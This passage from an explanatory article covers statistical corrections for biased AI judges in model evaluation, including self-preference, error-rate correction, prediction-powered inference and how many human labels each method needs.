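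Uncertainty could also explain part of the effect for the Qwen judges in the medical study. A judge that ranks at random will place a weak answer at 4.5 on average. If the answer is its own and most other judges rank it seventh, this looks like 2.5 places of favouritism. Random ranking can't explain the results for Terra or Opus, because it would have moved their answers down. Self-preference therefore seems to be real in at least some recent models, but a test without a suitable control can greatly overstate it.

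### How a biased judge reverses a ranking

Suppose model X truly succeeds on 50% of tasks and model Y on 55%. An AI judge passes X's work more readily than Y's, perhaps because X is from its own family or writes more persuasively:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 55% |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 95% | 85% |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 35% | 25% |
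| Score from the judge | 65% | 58% |

X's score is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.65, and Y's is 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.58, so X leads by 7 points even though it is the worse model.

Even a judge with the same error rates for every model gives distorted scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It overstates success rates below 75% and understates those above. Like random mistakes in an answer key, these errors shrink the gaps between models but do not change their order.

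### Correction by the judge's error rates

The first repair, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, works backwards from the judge's score. People label a sample of answers as good or bad, and the researcher calculates what share of each the judge passed. If s is the share of good answers that it passed and f the share of bad ones, then

true success rate = (judge's score − f)/(s − f).

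With separate rates for each model, the formula recovers the truth:

- X: (0.65 − 0.35)/(0.95 − 0.35) = 0.50
- Y: (0.58 − 0.25)/(0.85 − 0.25) = 0.55

To save labels, a researcher might pool the two samples and use one pair of rates for both models. The pooled rates are about 90% and 30%, which give

- X: (0.65 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.58
- Y: (0.58 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.47

X now leads by almost 12 points instead of 7. Correcting with pooled rates subtracts the same amount from both scores and divides both by 0.6. As long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones, this widens the lead and cannot reverse it.

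Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A Mistral judge rated it 12.7 points less accurate, and correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correction with separate error rates gave an estimate close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

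The interval was so wide because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's good answers from its bad ones. The difference s − f was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies sampling error. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and checking whether it differs between them. It did differ in the biology test, which gave a clear warning. But in the example of X and Y, s − f is 0.60 for both models and the pooled correction still fails, so researchers should compare s and f separately. Fiedler includes both rates in a reporting checklist and warns there that equal values of s − f do not prove that sharing is safe.

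### Prediction-powered inference

The other repair, prediction-powered inference, does not need the judge's error rates. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on a small random sample, then corrects the judge's score on all answers by that amount:

1. The judge grades all of a model's answers.
2. People grade a random sample of the same answers.
3. The researcher subtracts the judge's average on the sample from the human average.
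4. The researcher adds this human-minus-judge gap to the judge's score on all answers.

Suppose people pass 52% of a sample of X's answers and the judge passes 67% of the same sample. The gap is −15 points. The judge passes 65% of all X's answers, so the estimate for X is 65 − 15 = 50%. For Y, people pass 53% of the sample and the judge passes 56%. The judge passes 58% of all Y's answers, so the estimate is 58 − 3 = 55%. The human grades alone would have put Y only 1 point ahead. The judge's scores add information because they show that X's sample was slightly better than X's answers overall, and Y's was slightly worse.

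Pooling fails here too. Applying the average gap of −9 points to both models changes the estimates to 56% for X and 49% for Y, so X's false lead stays at 7 points. Using shared error rates instead makes the error larger. Both repairs also work for votes, where the "success rate" is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model to another.

A refinement gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample).

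Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, while λ = 0 ignores the judge, which is best if its verdicts are useless. For X, the best λ is about 0.66 if the judge has graded a very large number of answers.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than error-rate correction. But prediction-powered inference depends more on having a representative sample. Suppose people labelled only X's answers to easy questions, of which 80% are good. If the judge's error rates are unchanged, it passes 83% of these, so the gap is only −3 points and prediction-powered inference gives an estimate of 62% for X instead of 50%. Error-rate correction still gives 50%, an advantage that Lee and colleagues emphasize, but it loses this advantage if the judge's error rates differ between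 easy and hard questions.

### Coverage and the number of labels

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, and its coverage is the share of experiments in which it does. In Fiedler's simulations, one model was truly 5 points better than another, and prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model stayed close to 95% coverage throughout. Correction with shared error rates had coverage below 95% even with a moderately good judge. When the judge was much better at grading one model than the other, this correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected scores.

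The method was less accurate on the real biology questions. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals did not contain the true value. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal, it was within about 1 point of the true difference. The correction is unbiased over many random samples, but the estimate from any one sample can be far off by chance.

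The methods differ greatly in how many human labels they need. The table gives the number of labels per model at which the true 5-point difference between X and Y would just reach statistical significance. These numbers apply when the judge has graded an unlimited number of answers and people label separate random samples for the two models.

| Method | Human labels per model |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | about 760 |
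| Error-rate correction | about 1,240 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | about 570 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | about 470 |

Error-rate correction does worse here than ignoring the judge, because it uses the labels only to learn about the judge's errors and discards their direct evidence of how often the model succeeds. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the estimated success rate is zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. With 200 labels, the interval for X would be about 17 points wide.

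In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) sets an absolute minimum of 15 human labels, below which the accompanying software reports no statistics. That is far too few for a close comparison, because the estimate for X would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

Arawjo also advises using a judge only if its squared correlation with human grades is at least 0.2, and preferably 0.4. With unlimited verdicts and the best λ, the squared correlation is the share of human labels that the judge can save, so a value of 0.2 saves only a fifth. In the example, the squared correlation is just under 0.4, so the number of labels needed falls from about 760 to 470.

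The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge scores produced too many false findings, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Agreement measures errors on individual answers, and it can be high even when those errors consistently favor one model and so bias a comparison of averages. If a judge grades 10,000 answers from each of two equally good models and raises one model's pass rate by 2 percentage points, that bias alone will usually produce a statistically significant difference.

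Small samples can still help when the differences are large enough. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding an AI judge's verdicts to 30 human labels reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as adding 18 more human labels would. In a second test, 8,400 AI verdicts alone could not separate three versions of a working search system, but adding 100 human labels was enough to rank them. A trial with customers confirmed the ranking, though a random guess had a one in six chance of being right.

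### Barring judges from the tested model's family

A developer can also prevent some favouritism without human labels by excluding judges from the family of the model under test. When Apartsin and Aperstein tried this in CoEval, dropping judges from the same company changed no ranking and moved scores by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. There was probably little favouritism to remove. GPT-4o-mini, which both competed and judged, favoured itself by 0.04 on clinical questions and was 0.04 too harsh on itself on legal questions and drug interactions. Each subject had only 40 questions.

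Excluding related judges can create a new error, because different models are then graded by different panels. In the grid of three models, excluding each model's verdict on itself gives A an average of 80, B 67.5 and C 62.5. Without favouritism or differences in leniency, the scores would be 80, 70 and 60. B scores too low because it is a lenient judge and no longer grades itself, while C scores too high because it is a strict judge and no longer grades itself. The gap between B and C is now 5 points, which is further from the correct 10 than the 8.7 points with all three judges. The developer can avoid this error by adjusting for each judge's leniency first, or by using the same judges for every model and choosing them from families that are not competing.

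Neither solution removes a bias that judges from different families share. In PRIMEAPE, judges from the same family agreed barely more often than judges from different families. The five best judges came from five different companies. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed, so excluding any one judge would not have changed those verdicts.
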